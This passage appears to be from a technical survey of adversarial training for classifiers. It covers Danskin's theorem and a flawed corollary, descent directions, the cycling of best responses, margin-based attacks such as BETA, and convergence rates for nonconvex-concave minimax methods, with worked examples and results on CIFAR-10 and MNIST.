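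The loss of separability also makes the attack harder to compute. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train against a 2-Wasserstein adversary. The right step length for one image and the projection back into the ball both depend on the gradients at all the other images, and both change whenever the parameters do. Recomputing them over the whole training set at every update would be too slow, so they estimate the global gradient scale from a random tenth of the data, keep a moving average of it, and give each batch its own share of the budget.

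## What an exact attack does not guarantee

To reduce the robust loss, training requires a direction in which to move the parameters as well as the value of the loss. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the gradient at the attacked inputs, with the perturbations held fixed, is the gradient of the robust loss.

### Danskin's theorem

For a single training input, write $g(\theta,\delta)=\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)$ and $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$, and let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. In the version that Mądry and colleagues state, $S$ is nonempty and compact, $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then $\phi$ has a directional derivative in every direction $h$, namely

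$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

The left side is the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the parameters start to move from $\theta$ in the direction $h$. The right side has a maximum because, if several perturbations tie at $\theta$, the adversary can respond to the move by switching to the one whose loss increases most.

If every maximizer has the same parameter gradient $v$, the formula reduces to $h^\top v$ for all $h$, so $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $v$. This condition always holds when the maximizer is unique. Papers often quote only this case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, for example, gives the theorem as an equation between two gradients.

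The theorem requires the loss to be differentiable in $\theta$, but not convex in $\theta$ or concave in $\delta$. Differentiability fails for networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and have a slope that jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the non-differentiable points have measure zero and that training will never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* instead uses a more general version of the theorem for locally Lipschitz functions, which replaces the gradient with a set of generalized gradients.

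In both versions, the perturbation must be a global maximizer. Suppose $g=\delta^2\theta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $\theta>0$. The robust loss is $\theta$, which has slope 1. A gradient attack that starts at $\delta=0$ stays there, where the parameter gradient is zero, so training stops even though lowering $\theta$ would still reduce the robust loss.

### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. Let $\bar\delta$ be any maximizer, and let $v$ be the parameter gradient at $\bar\delta$. Their corollary states that $-v$ is a descent direction for $\phi$ whenever $v$ is nonzero, so a small enough step along it reduces the robust loss. This is correct when the maximizer is unique. But when several maximizers tie, the step can raise the robust loss however small the learning rate is, as Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding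 Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

The proof applies Danskin's formula to $h=v$ and finds that $\phi'(\theta;v)\ge\|v\|^2>0$, so moving along the gradient raises $\phi$. Its mistake is to conclude that moving against the gradient lowers $\phi$, which would follow if $\phi$ were differentiable. But $\phi$ can have a kink where maximizers tie, and a function can rise on both sides of a kink, as $|u|$ does at zero. Applying the formula to $-v$ gives only $\phi'(\theta;-v)\ge-\|v\|^2$, which does not rule out a positive value.

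An example with two parameters shows the failure. Let

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2,\qquad \delta\in[-1,1],$$

so that the robust loss is $\phi(\theta)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(0,0)$, every $\delta$ is a maximizer, and an exact attack may return $\delta=1$. The parameter gradient there is $(1,2)$. A step of size $t$ against it leads to $(-t,-2t)$, where the robust loss is $-t+4t=3t$. The loss has gone up by $3t$ for every positive $t$. A step of size $t$ along $(-1,0)$ would have lowered it by $t$.

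The inner problem here is linear in $\delta$, hence concave, and the attack solves it exactly. The step still fails because it treats the adversary's choice of $\delta$ as fixed. It lowers the loss at $\delta=1$ by $5t$, but the adversary can switch to $\delta=-1$.

The same example undermines another argument by Mądry and colleagues. When PGD finds only a local maximum, they restrict the adversary to a subset of $S$ in which that maximum is global. They note that the gradient then gives a descent direction for the restricted problem. If the subset contains only $\delta=1$, a step in that direction lowers the restricted loss by $5t$ but raises the robust loss by $3t$.

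Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, use the shorter example $g=\theta\delta$ on the same interval. At $\theta=0$, the gradient at $\delta=1$ is 1, but $-1$ is not a descent direction for $|\theta|$. This disproves the corollary, but the failure is milder because $\theta=0$ already minimizes $|\theta|$, so no descent direction exists.

### Danskin's Descent Direction

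Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method that uses all the maximizers to look for the steepest descent direction, the unit vector $h$ that makes $\phi'(\theta;h)$ as negative as possible. Let $C$ be the convex hull of the parameter gradients at the maximizers, the set of all their weighted averages. By a standard minimax argument, the steepest descent direction points opposite to the shortest vector in $C$. If $C$ contains the zero vector, no direction gives a first-order decrease.

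In practice, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, DDi works with a finite set of adversarial examples and takes the best convex combination of their gradients. With gradients $v_1,\dots,v_k$, it solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^k\alpha_jv_j\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1 .$$

In the two-parameter example, the gradients at $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, and a step in the opposite direction reduces the robust loss. If the attack had returned only $\delta=1$, DDi would have taken the same bad step as ordinary adversarial training. DDi therefore needs several maximizers of each inner problem and a parameter gradient at each, whereas ordinary adversarial training needs only one maximizer and its gradient.

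On CIFAR-10, using smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robustness rose faster early in training. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher also shows an ablation that adds back batch normalization, ReLU and momentum, which the theory does not cover. The comparison supports DDi under conditions close to the theorem's assumptions, but not as a replacement for PGD in ordinary networks.

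*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports a less favourable test on text, in which a classifier trained with DDi on film reviews faced four attacks. Under DeepWordBug, which alters characters, its accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 20.1% for ordinary training. But the DDi classifier was extremely overconfident, and its predicted probabilities barely responded to changes in the text, so the attack had little to guide its search.

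To undo this, the experimenters divided the classifier's output scores by a constant fitted on validation data, attacked the rescaled classifier, and tested the original one on the resulting texts. Accuracy dropped to 22.9%. Under each of the four attacks, the DDi classifier's accuracy ended up within three points of that of an ordinarily trained classifier.

A classifier trained with normalized gradients but no adversary showed the same pattern. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug fell from 59.1% to 21.1% after rescaling. Normalization may therefore explain most of DDi's apparent gain on text. It is unknown whether normalization also contributed to the CIFAR-10 result.

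### How often ties matter

Ties matter only when the tied perturbations have different parameter gradients. Suppose $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$, and $\delta^*$ is a maximizer there. The function $\phi-g(\cdot,\delta^*)$ is never negative and equals zero at $\theta$, so its gradient at $\theta$ must be zero. Every maximizer therefore gives the gradient of $\phi$. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves this result for vector-valued parameters, extending a theorem by Milgrom and Segal. Under Danskin's assumptions, $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz and therefore differentiable at almost every point.

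Kinks still matter, because minimizing a maximum tends to lead towards them. In the two-parameter example, any method that lowers $\phi$ pushes $\theta_2$ towards zero, where the tie occurs. Gradient descent also takes finite steps, so a near-tie can have the same effect as a tie. At $\theta=(0,0.05)$, the perturbation $\delta=1$ is the unique maximizer and the robust loss is 0.1. A step with learning rate 0.1 overshoots the kink and lands at $(-0.1,-0.15)$, where the robust loss is 0.2. With this learning rate, the loss rises whenever $|\theta_2|$ is below 0.075.

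Cevher shows that in trained networks, attacks started from different points return perturbations that stay well apart but have similarly high losses, and concludes that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. Mądry and colleagues also found many separate local maxima with similar losses. These observations concern the perturbations and their losses, whereas Danskin's formula depends on the parameter gradients.

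Some ties between maximizers are harmless because the tied maximizers give the same parameter gradient. In the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues inspected, only three of the 32 first-layer filters were in use, and each only applied a threshold to the pixels. If a pixel stays below all the thresholds whatever the adversary does, changing it affects neither the loss nor the parameter gradient. An image with a dark background can therefore have infinitely many such maximizers.

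Even a bad step may not do lasting harm. In the two-parameter example, the step from $(0,0)$ leads to $(-t,-2t)$. The unique maximizer there is $\delta=-1$, with gradient $(1,-2)$, so the next step leads to $(-2t,0)$. If the attack returns $\delta=1$ at every tie, the robust loss takes the values $0,\,3t,\,-2t,\,t,\,-4t$, while steps along $(-1,0)$ would give $0,\,-t,\,-2t,\,-3t,\,-4t$. The two sequences agree after every second step.

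*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a form of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the parameters. It shows that the gradient at any maximizer is a subgradient of the worst-case loss $\phi$, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph of $\phi$ and never rises above it. A small enough step against a subgradient brings the parameters closer to any given point where $\phi$ is lower, even if the step raises $\phi$. Subgradient methods therefore converge when their steps shrink suitably. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the argument is only suggestive for them.

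Momentum may also help because it averages successive gradients. In the example, the average of $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ is the vector that DDi computes. This could partly explain why standard training works despite ties, though it does not explain the effect of batch normalization.

Mądry and colleagues' main evidence was that the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training. This is good evidence that the updates reduced the loss under the attack, but it cannot establish that each update was a descent direction for the robust loss, which they did not measure.

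### Alternating best responses can cycle

Danskin's theorem concerns a single update. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens over many rounds when the adversary and the defender both respond exactly. In each round, the adversary finds the worst perturbation of every input for the current model, and the defender then fully trains a new model on the perturbed data. The model is a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on $\|w\|^2$, so each player can solve its problem exactly.

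Suppose the features are independent given the label $y$, and feature $j$ has mean $y\mu_j$. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_j|\le\epsilon$, since the adversary can then move its mean to zero or change the mean's sign. If the current model gives positive weight to a non-robust feature with positive $\mu_j$, the adversary shifts the feature by $-y\epsilon$. Its mean becomes $y(\mu_j-\epsilon)$, which no longer has the same sign as the label, so the model fitted to the shifted data gives the feature zero or negative weight. If that weight is negative, the adversary shifts the feature by $+y\epsilon$ instead, and the next weight cannot be negative.

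Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights do not converge when the data contain enough non-robust features and the penalty is large enough. Their example has one feature that usually equals the label and many that are only weakly correlated with it. A model can predict very well by combining the weak features, so training keeps returning to them.

The cycle already appears with one feature. Let it equal $0.1y$, let $\epsilon=0.25$, and let the defender minimize $\max(0,1-m)+w^2/2$, where $m$ is the margin.

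1. If $w>0$, the attack changes the feature to $-0.15y$, and the best new weight is $-0.15$.
2. If $w<0$, the attack changes the feature to $0.35y$, and the best new weight is $0.35$.

The weight then alternates between $-0.15$ and $0.35$ forever. With the closed form for the worst perturbation, the defender can instead minimize the robust objective directly. Near zero it equals

$$1-0.1w+0.25|w|+\tfrac12w^2 ,$$

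which has its minimum of 1 at $w=0$. The two models in the cycle have values of 1.064 and 1.114.

For their general setting, Balcan and colleagues prove that minimizing the closed-form robust objective gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. They also prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, which is an attack and a model that are best responses to each other. Every equilibrium has the same model, which also gives zero weight to the non-robust features.

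At the equilibrium they construct, the adversary subtracts each non-robust feature's mean, so the feature carries no information about the label. In the one-feature example, the shift is $-0.1y$. At $w=0$ every perturbation gives the same loss, so this shift is as good for the adversary as any other, but an attack that always uses its full budget never produces it. The parameter gradient at $w=0$ ranges from $-0.35$ to $0.15$, depending on the perturbation, and is zero only for the shift of $-0.1y$. If an exact attack returns any other perturbation, the gradient does not show that the model is already optimal.

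The cycle depends on fitting the model completely before each new attack, but the usual training loop takes only one gradient step between attacks. With a learning rate of 0.1 in the one-feature example, the weight moves from 0.35 towards zero and then stays within 0.035 of it. Reducing the learning rate narrows this band. The theorem therefore shows that exact solutions to both subproblems are not enough, but it does not show that standard adversarial training fails on linear models.

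Balcan and colleagues also ran experiments, fitting the models with stochastic gradient methods. On synthetic data with 10,000 training points, the weights kept fluctuating during alternating training. The classifier had perfect accuracy on unperturbed test data but zero robust accuracy. Training on the closed-form objective was more stable.

### Cross-entropy and classification error

So far the robust loss has been the quantity to minimize, but users usually care about the robust error rate, the share of inputs that the adversary can make the model misclassify. Classification error jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods cannot use it directly. Adversarial training normally replaces the error with the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

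Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause an error, even when another perturbation does. Suppose there are ten classes, the first one is correct, and the adversary can produce either of two predictions:

| Prediction | Probability of class 1 | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Result |
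|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An exact attack on the cross-entropy selects A and finds no error. This can happen only with three or more classes. With two, the cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so maximizing the cross-entropy is the same as minimizing the margin.

Robey and colleagues conclude that the use of cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. For the attacker the objection is sound, but for the defender this goes too far. A misclassified input has a probability of at most one half for its correct label, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log2\approx0.693$. It follows that

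$$\text{robust error rate}\;\le\;\frac{\phi(\theta)}{\log 2},$$

where $\phi$ is now the average robust cross-entropy. If $\phi(\theta)=0.07$, the adversary can cause errors on at most about 10% of inputs. The bound is useless once $\phi(\theta)$ exceeds 0.693, and it needs the true robust loss rather than the loss that an inexact attack reached.

A classifier can have a nearly minimal robust loss and still have a high robust error rate. Suppose that all inputs are identical and the two labels are equally likely. A score of zero throughout the perturbation set gives the lowest possible robust logistic loss, $\log 2$. If the score varies between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ within the set, the robust loss is 0.698, only 0.005 higher. But the adversary can then make the classifier wrong for either label, so its robust error rate is 100%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.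 Robey and colleagues point to theoretical work on when a surrogate for the error rate avoids this problem, including a dispute over whether any convex loss does so for linear models.

Their own proposal gives the two players different objectives. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The defender still minimizes the cross-entropy, but the adversary maximizes the negative margin,

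$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\,\ell(\theta;x+\delta^*,y)\quad\text{with}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimization problem that contains the solution of another. If the maximum of the negated margin is positive, $\delta^*$ causes an error; otherwise no allowed perturbation does. The reformulation is exact, but the inner problem is still nonconcave for a neural network, and finding its global maximum is no easier in general.

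The change also means that Danskin's theorem no longer applies. When the attacker and defender use the same loss, the training step can, by that theorem, ignore how the worst perturbation moves with the parameters. In the bilevel problem, $\delta^*$ maximizes the margin objective instead of the cross-entropy, so its movement can affect the defender's loss to first order. This effect is zero if $\delta^*$ stays at the same corner of the perturbation set, but not in general. Robey and colleagues' training algorithm computes the parameter gradient at the perturbation it has found and does not correct for this movement.

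Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate search towards each wrong class. Each search follows the gradient of that class's negative margin with a standard optimizer such as RMSprop and projects the result back into the perturbation set. BETA then returns the perturbation with the highest negative margin. On CIFAR-10 this means nine searches per image, so ten steps of BETA take about nine times as many gradient computations as ten steps of PGD.

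Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$ and tested each with five attacks, including BETA and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on validation data. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
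|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training is less than a point ahead of PGD in robust test accuracy. Its lead is larger at the end of training because it avoids robust overfitting, a late fall in that accuracy. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the bilevel formulation, but BETA also searches much harder than PGD with the same number of steps, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

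The networks trained with PGD give some idea of how much the choice of attack loss matters. At the best checkpoint, 40 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy left 45.9% accuracy, while ten-step BETA left 43.6%. BETA therefore found errors on at least 2.3% of test images where PGD found none, though some of these may be due to BETA's nine separate searches rather than its loss. In Mądry and colleagues' earlier CIFAR-10 tests, the cross-entropy attack was the stronger one. Twenty steps of PGD on the cross-entropy left 45.8% accuracy, while 30 steps on a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner left 46.8%.

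Robey and colleagues also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models. With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA left the models' accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. However, the existing targeted version of APGD matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

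## Convergence theorems for a concave inner problem

A gradient attack rarely lands exactly on a maximizer. But if the loss is concave in the perturbation, the attack can come as close as the trainer is willing to pay for, and optimization researchers have proved convergence theorems for this case. The theorems assume that $g(\theta,\delta)$ is concave in $\delta$ and that the perturbation set $S$ is convex and bounded. Most also assume that $g$ is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved in $(\theta,\delta)$. The loss may be nonconvex in $\theta$. The function to minimize is

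$$\Phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta),$$

which is the robust loss, written $\phi$ above. Here $\delta$ can stand for the perturbations of all the training inputs together.

### Near-stationary points of a function with kinks

$\Phi$ can have kinks even if $g$ has none, as in the earlier example $g=\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, where $\Phi=|\theta|$. The size of the slope is then useless as a measure of progress, since it is 1 at both $\theta=100$ and $\theta=0.0001$. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) point out in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that finding a point with a small slope is as hard here as solving the problem exactly.

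The standard remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of $\Phi$. With the usual choice of its parameter, it is

$$\tilde\Phi(\theta)=\min_w\big\{\Phi(w)+M\|w-\theta\|^2\big\}.$$

The minimum has a unique solution $p(\theta)$ because $\Phi$ is weakly convex, meaning that $\Phi(\theta)+\tfrac M2\|\theta\|^2$ is convex. This holds because $g$ plus the same term is convex in $\theta$ for every fixed $\delta$, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The envelope is differentiable, and *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) gives its gradient, which is $2M(\theta-p(\theta))$ with this parameter.

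A point $\theta$ is near-stationary with tolerance $\tau$ if the envelope's gradient there has norm at most $\tau$. Some point within $\tau/(2M)$ of $\theta$ then has a subgradient of $\Phi$ of norm at most $\tau$. For $\Phi(\theta)=|\theta|$ with $M=1$, the envelope equals $\theta^2$ near zero and has slope $2\theta$, so with $\tau=0.1$ every $\theta$ between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ is near-stationary.

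Nothing in this definition uses concavity in $\delta$. Concavity matters only for computing the maximum.

### Gradient descent ascent

Gradient descent ascent (GDA) moves both players at once, with step size $a$ for the parameters and $b$ for the perturbation:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-a\nabla_\theta g(\theta_t,\delta_t),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t+b\nabla_\delta g(\theta_t,\delta_t)\big).$$

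The usual adversarial training loop starts a fresh attack at every update. GDA instead keeps the old perturbation and improves it by one step, so adversarial training with GDA would require storing a perturbation for every training input.

With equal step sizes, GDA can fail even on easy problems. Take

$$g(\theta,\delta)=-\tfrac12\theta^2+\theta\delta-\tfrac14\delta^2$$

with no limit on $\delta$. The best response is $\delta=2\theta$, so $\Phi=\tfrac12\theta^2$, with its minimum at zero. If $a=b=0.1$, the iterates spiral outwards and grow by about 2.7% per step. If $b$ is raised to 0.4, they spiral inwards and shrink by about 4% per step. For a fixed $\delta$, the loss curves downwards in $\theta$, so the parameters run away from zero unless the adversary reacts fast enough to stop them.

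Two-timescale GDA therefore makes $a$ much smaller than $b$. Lin and colleagues gave the first convergence rates for it that hold after finitely many steps. The proof is awkward because $\delta_t$ need not be close to the maximizer at any particular step, so a single step may move the parameters in the wrong direction. They therefore treat the inner problem as a concave maximization whose objective changes slowly. The guarantee applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run.

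How much smaller must $a$ be? Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, answers this under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\delta g(\theta,\delta)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(\Phi(\theta)-g(\theta,\delta)\big).$$

This condition allows some nonconcave losses, but every stationary point must still be a global maximum. Ha proves that the best choice of ratio $b/a$ is of order $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa=M/\mu$ is the condition number, and that GDA can fail to find a stationary point when the ratio is of smaller order. The result applies when $\delta$ ranges over the whole space, whereas adversarial training restricts $\delta$ to a bounded set.

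### Nested loops and smoothing

Nested-loop methods run many ascent steps on $\delta$ before each step on $\theta$. The simplest is adversarial training with a long enough attack. Its outer loop amounts to gradient descent on $\Phi$ with slightly inaccurate gradients.

Faster versions also change the outer problem. For a strongly concave inner problem, *A first-order method for nonconvex-strongly-concave constrained minimax optimization* (Lu and Mei, 2024) proposes a method that repeats three steps.

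1. Add $M\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_k$ is the current point. This outweighs any downward curvature in $\theta$, so the new problem is strongly convex in $\theta$ and strongly concave in $\delta$.
2. Solve the new problem approximately with an accelerated method, to a tolerance that shrinks as $k$ grows. The answer is $\theta_{k+1}$.
3. Stop if $\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|\le\tau/(4M)$. Otherwise, return to the first step with the added term centred at $\theta_{k+1}$.

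When the centre barely moves, the added term has almost no gradient, so the point is nearly stationary for the original problem too. Ma, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, object that methods with several nested loops have good theoretical rates but are hard to tune in practice.

Smoothed GDA, from *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, gets a similar effect with a single loop. It adds $\tfrac p2\|\theta-z\|^2$ to the loss, with $p>3M$. Each iteration takes one descent step in $\theta$ and one ascent step in $\delta$, then moves the centre $z$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $\theta$. The slow-moving centre damps the oscillations that plain GDA shows with constant step sizes.

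### Rates and lower bounds

The table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed for tolerance $\tau$, up to constants and logarithms. The last two rows are for losses with kinks, and the final row counts loss evaluations instead. "Pair" means that the method finds a pair $(\theta,\delta)$ that is near-stationary in the sense of the game stationarity introduced earlier. Strongly concave means that $g+\tfrac\mu2\|\delta\|^2$ is still concave in $\delta$.

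| Method or bound | Strongly concave in $\delta$ | Merely concave in $\delta$ | Near-stationary for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale GDA | $\kappa^2\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Two-timescale GDA, noisy gradients | $\kappa^3\tau^{-4}$ | $\tau^{-8}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Long attack before each descent step | $\kappa^2\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Nested loops with an added quadratic | $\sqrt\kappa\,\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-3}$ | pair (first rate), $\Phi$ (second rate) |
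| Smoothed GDA | – | $\tau^{-4}$; $\tau^{-2}$ for a finite maximum | pair |
| Best known method, noisy gradients | – | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Lower bound, exact gradients | $\sqrt\kappa\,\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-3}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Lower bound, noisy gradients | $\sqrt\kappa\,\tau^{-2}+\kappa^{1/3}\tau^{-4}$ | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\Phi$ |
| Kinks, weakly convex in $\theta$, noisy GDA | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\tau^{-8}$ | $\Phi$ |
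| Kinks, no weak convexity, loss values only | $r^{-3}\tau^{-6}$ | $r^{-5}\tau^{-8}$ | $\Phi$, within radius $r$ |

Halving the tolerance multiplies the computation by 4 with strong concavity, where it scales as $\tau^{-2}$, and by 64 without it, where it scales as $\tau^{-6}$. The rates for pairs look better than the equivalent rates for $\Phi$. When Lin and colleagues convert two earlier results, $\tau^{-3.5}$ becomes $\tau^{-7}$ and $\tau^{-4}$ becomes $\tau^{-8}$.

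Until September 2026, nobody knew whether better methods could beat $\tau^{-3}$ in the merely concave case. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can in the broad class of methods that keep a coordinate at zero until some earlier gradient was nonzero there. Their worst-case problem is a chain in which each parameter coordinate stays at zero until information has passed through a whole block of the adversary's variables, and the envelope's gradient stays large until the last coordinate has moved. Letting $\mu$ tend to zero in the older strongly concave bounds does not give this result, because the maximizers in those constructions leave the bounded set. Smoothed GDA's $\tau^{-2}$ for a finite maximum does not contradict the lower bound, because it concerns pairs and needs extra assumptions, for example that candidates with zero weight have strictly lower losses than the worst one.

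These are worst-case counts over all functions of a given class. They don't predict how long a particular network takes to train.

The smooth rows do not cover networks with ReLU units. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) extends its analysis to losses with kinks, provided the loss is still weakly convex in $\theta$. A ReLU network can violate this condition, for instance where its loss behaves like $-|\theta|$, which has a sharp peak at zero and stays nonconvex after adding any multiple of $\theta^2$.

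*Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Shi and Luo, April 2026) drops the assumption of weak convexity. It uses Goldstein's looser notion of stationarity, in which $\theta$ counts as near-stationary if some weighted average of the subgradients within distance $r$ has norm at most $\tau$. The peak of $-|\theta|$ passes this test, since the slopes $1$ and $-1$ average to zero. The paper's methods estimate directions from loss values alone, and for the nested version in the last row, the computation required grows with the number of parameters to the power 5.5 in the merely concave case. For a million parameters, that factor is $10^{33}$. The result settles a question of principle, but the methods could not be used to train a network.

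### How the attack's error reaches the parameter gradient

Any attack that falls short of the worst-case loss by $\eta$ can give an inaccurate parameter gradient, and strong concavity gives an explicit bound on that error.

Let $\delta^*$ be the maximizer and $\hat\delta$ the attack's answer. Strong concavity, together with the stationarity condition at $\delta^*$, gives

$$\eta = g(\theta,\delta^*)-g(\theta,\hat\delta)\;\ge\;\tfrac\mu2\|\hat\delta-\delta^*\|^2 ,$$

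so the attack's answer lies within $\sqrt{2\eta/\mu}$ of the maximizer. The maximizer is unique, so by Danskin's theorem the gradient of $\Phi$ is the parameter gradient at $\delta^*$. If the parameter gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in $\delta$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\hat\delta)-\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|\;\le\;L\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\mu}} .$$

With $L=10$, $\mu=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the bound is $10\sqrt{0.02}\approx1.41$, so a small gap in the loss permits a large error in the gradient. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the attack would need a gap of 0.00005, 200 times smaller.

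The function $g=10\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$ attains the bound, with $\Phi=50\theta^2$. At $\theta=0.01$ the best perturbation is $0.1$ and the true gradient is 1. An attack that returns $-0.041$ has a gap of only 0.01, but the parameter gradient at that perturbation is $-0.41$, so the update moves $\theta$ away from the minimum. Such an error does less harm early in training. A small enough step against the computed gradient still lowers $\Phi$ as long as the norm of the true gradient exceeds 1.41.

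If the loss is concave but not strongly concave, then $\mu=0$ and the bound no longer applies. For example, when $g=\theta\delta$ and $\theta=0.005$, the perturbations $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ differ by only 0.01 in loss, but their gradients with respect to $\theta$ are $1$ and $-1$.

Concavity also lets the attacker check the gap without knowing the maximum. For any concave loss,

$$\Phi(\theta)-g(\theta,\hat\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}\,\langle\nabla_\delta g(\theta,\hat\delta),\,\delta-\hat\delta\rangle ,$$

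and for an $\ell_\infty$ ball the right side is a simple sum over pixels. In the strongly concave case with no limit on $\delta$, the gap is also at most $\|\nabla_\delta g\|^2/(2\mu)$. Ma and colleagues build their method on this second inequality. They minimize $g+\tfrac\beta2\|\nabla_\delta g\|^2$ over $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. If $\beta>1/\mu$, the added term makes up for any shortfall of the adversary, so the sum never drops below $\Phi$, and it has the same minimizers and stationary points as the original problem. Their line search then needs on the order of $\tau^{-2}$ iterations, and one version needs no advance knowledge of $\mu$.

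Neither check is valid for a nonconcave loss. In the earlier example, where the loss is $\delta^2$ on $[-1, 2]$, the right side of the first inequality is zero at $\delta=0$, but the gap is 4.

### Targeted attacks with weights on a simplex

Researchers have to change the problem to apply these theorems to image classifiers. The relaxation from the first section replaces the perturbation ball with ten targeted attacks per image and lets the adversary put weights on them. The weights don't raise the maximum loss the adversary can reach, but they help the learner when several attacks tie for that maximum, because it can then use an average of their gradients, much as Danskin's Descent Direction does.

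Each attack starts at image $x_i$ and follows the gradient of $Z_j-Z_{y_i}$, the score of class $j$ minus that of the correct class, projecting back into the ball. BETA uses the same kind of margin search, but here the learner then picks the candidate with the highest cross-entropy. When $j=y_i$, the gradient is zero and the attack returns its starting point, so only nine of the ten candidates come from real attacks.

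On MNIST, with 40 attack steps in training and $\epsilon=0.4$, a network trained with smoothed GDA kept 94.51% accuracy under 40-step PGD at the same radius. An earlier nested-loop method for the same relaxed problem reached 94.22%, and TRADES 94.11%. The main gain was in speed, as smoothed GDA brought the loss below 0.2 in 5 passes over the data, while the nested-loop method needed more than 14.

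The CIFAR-10 experiment used ten attack steps of size 0.007 with $\epsilon=0.031$ and compared the two methods after 30 passes. Smoothed GDA reached 38.5% robust accuracy and 82.6% accuracy on unperturbed images. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, ten-step PGD training reached 43.6% robust accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks at nearly the same radius. The training set-ups differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the relaxation does harm, but it doesn't show a benefit from the convergence theorem either.

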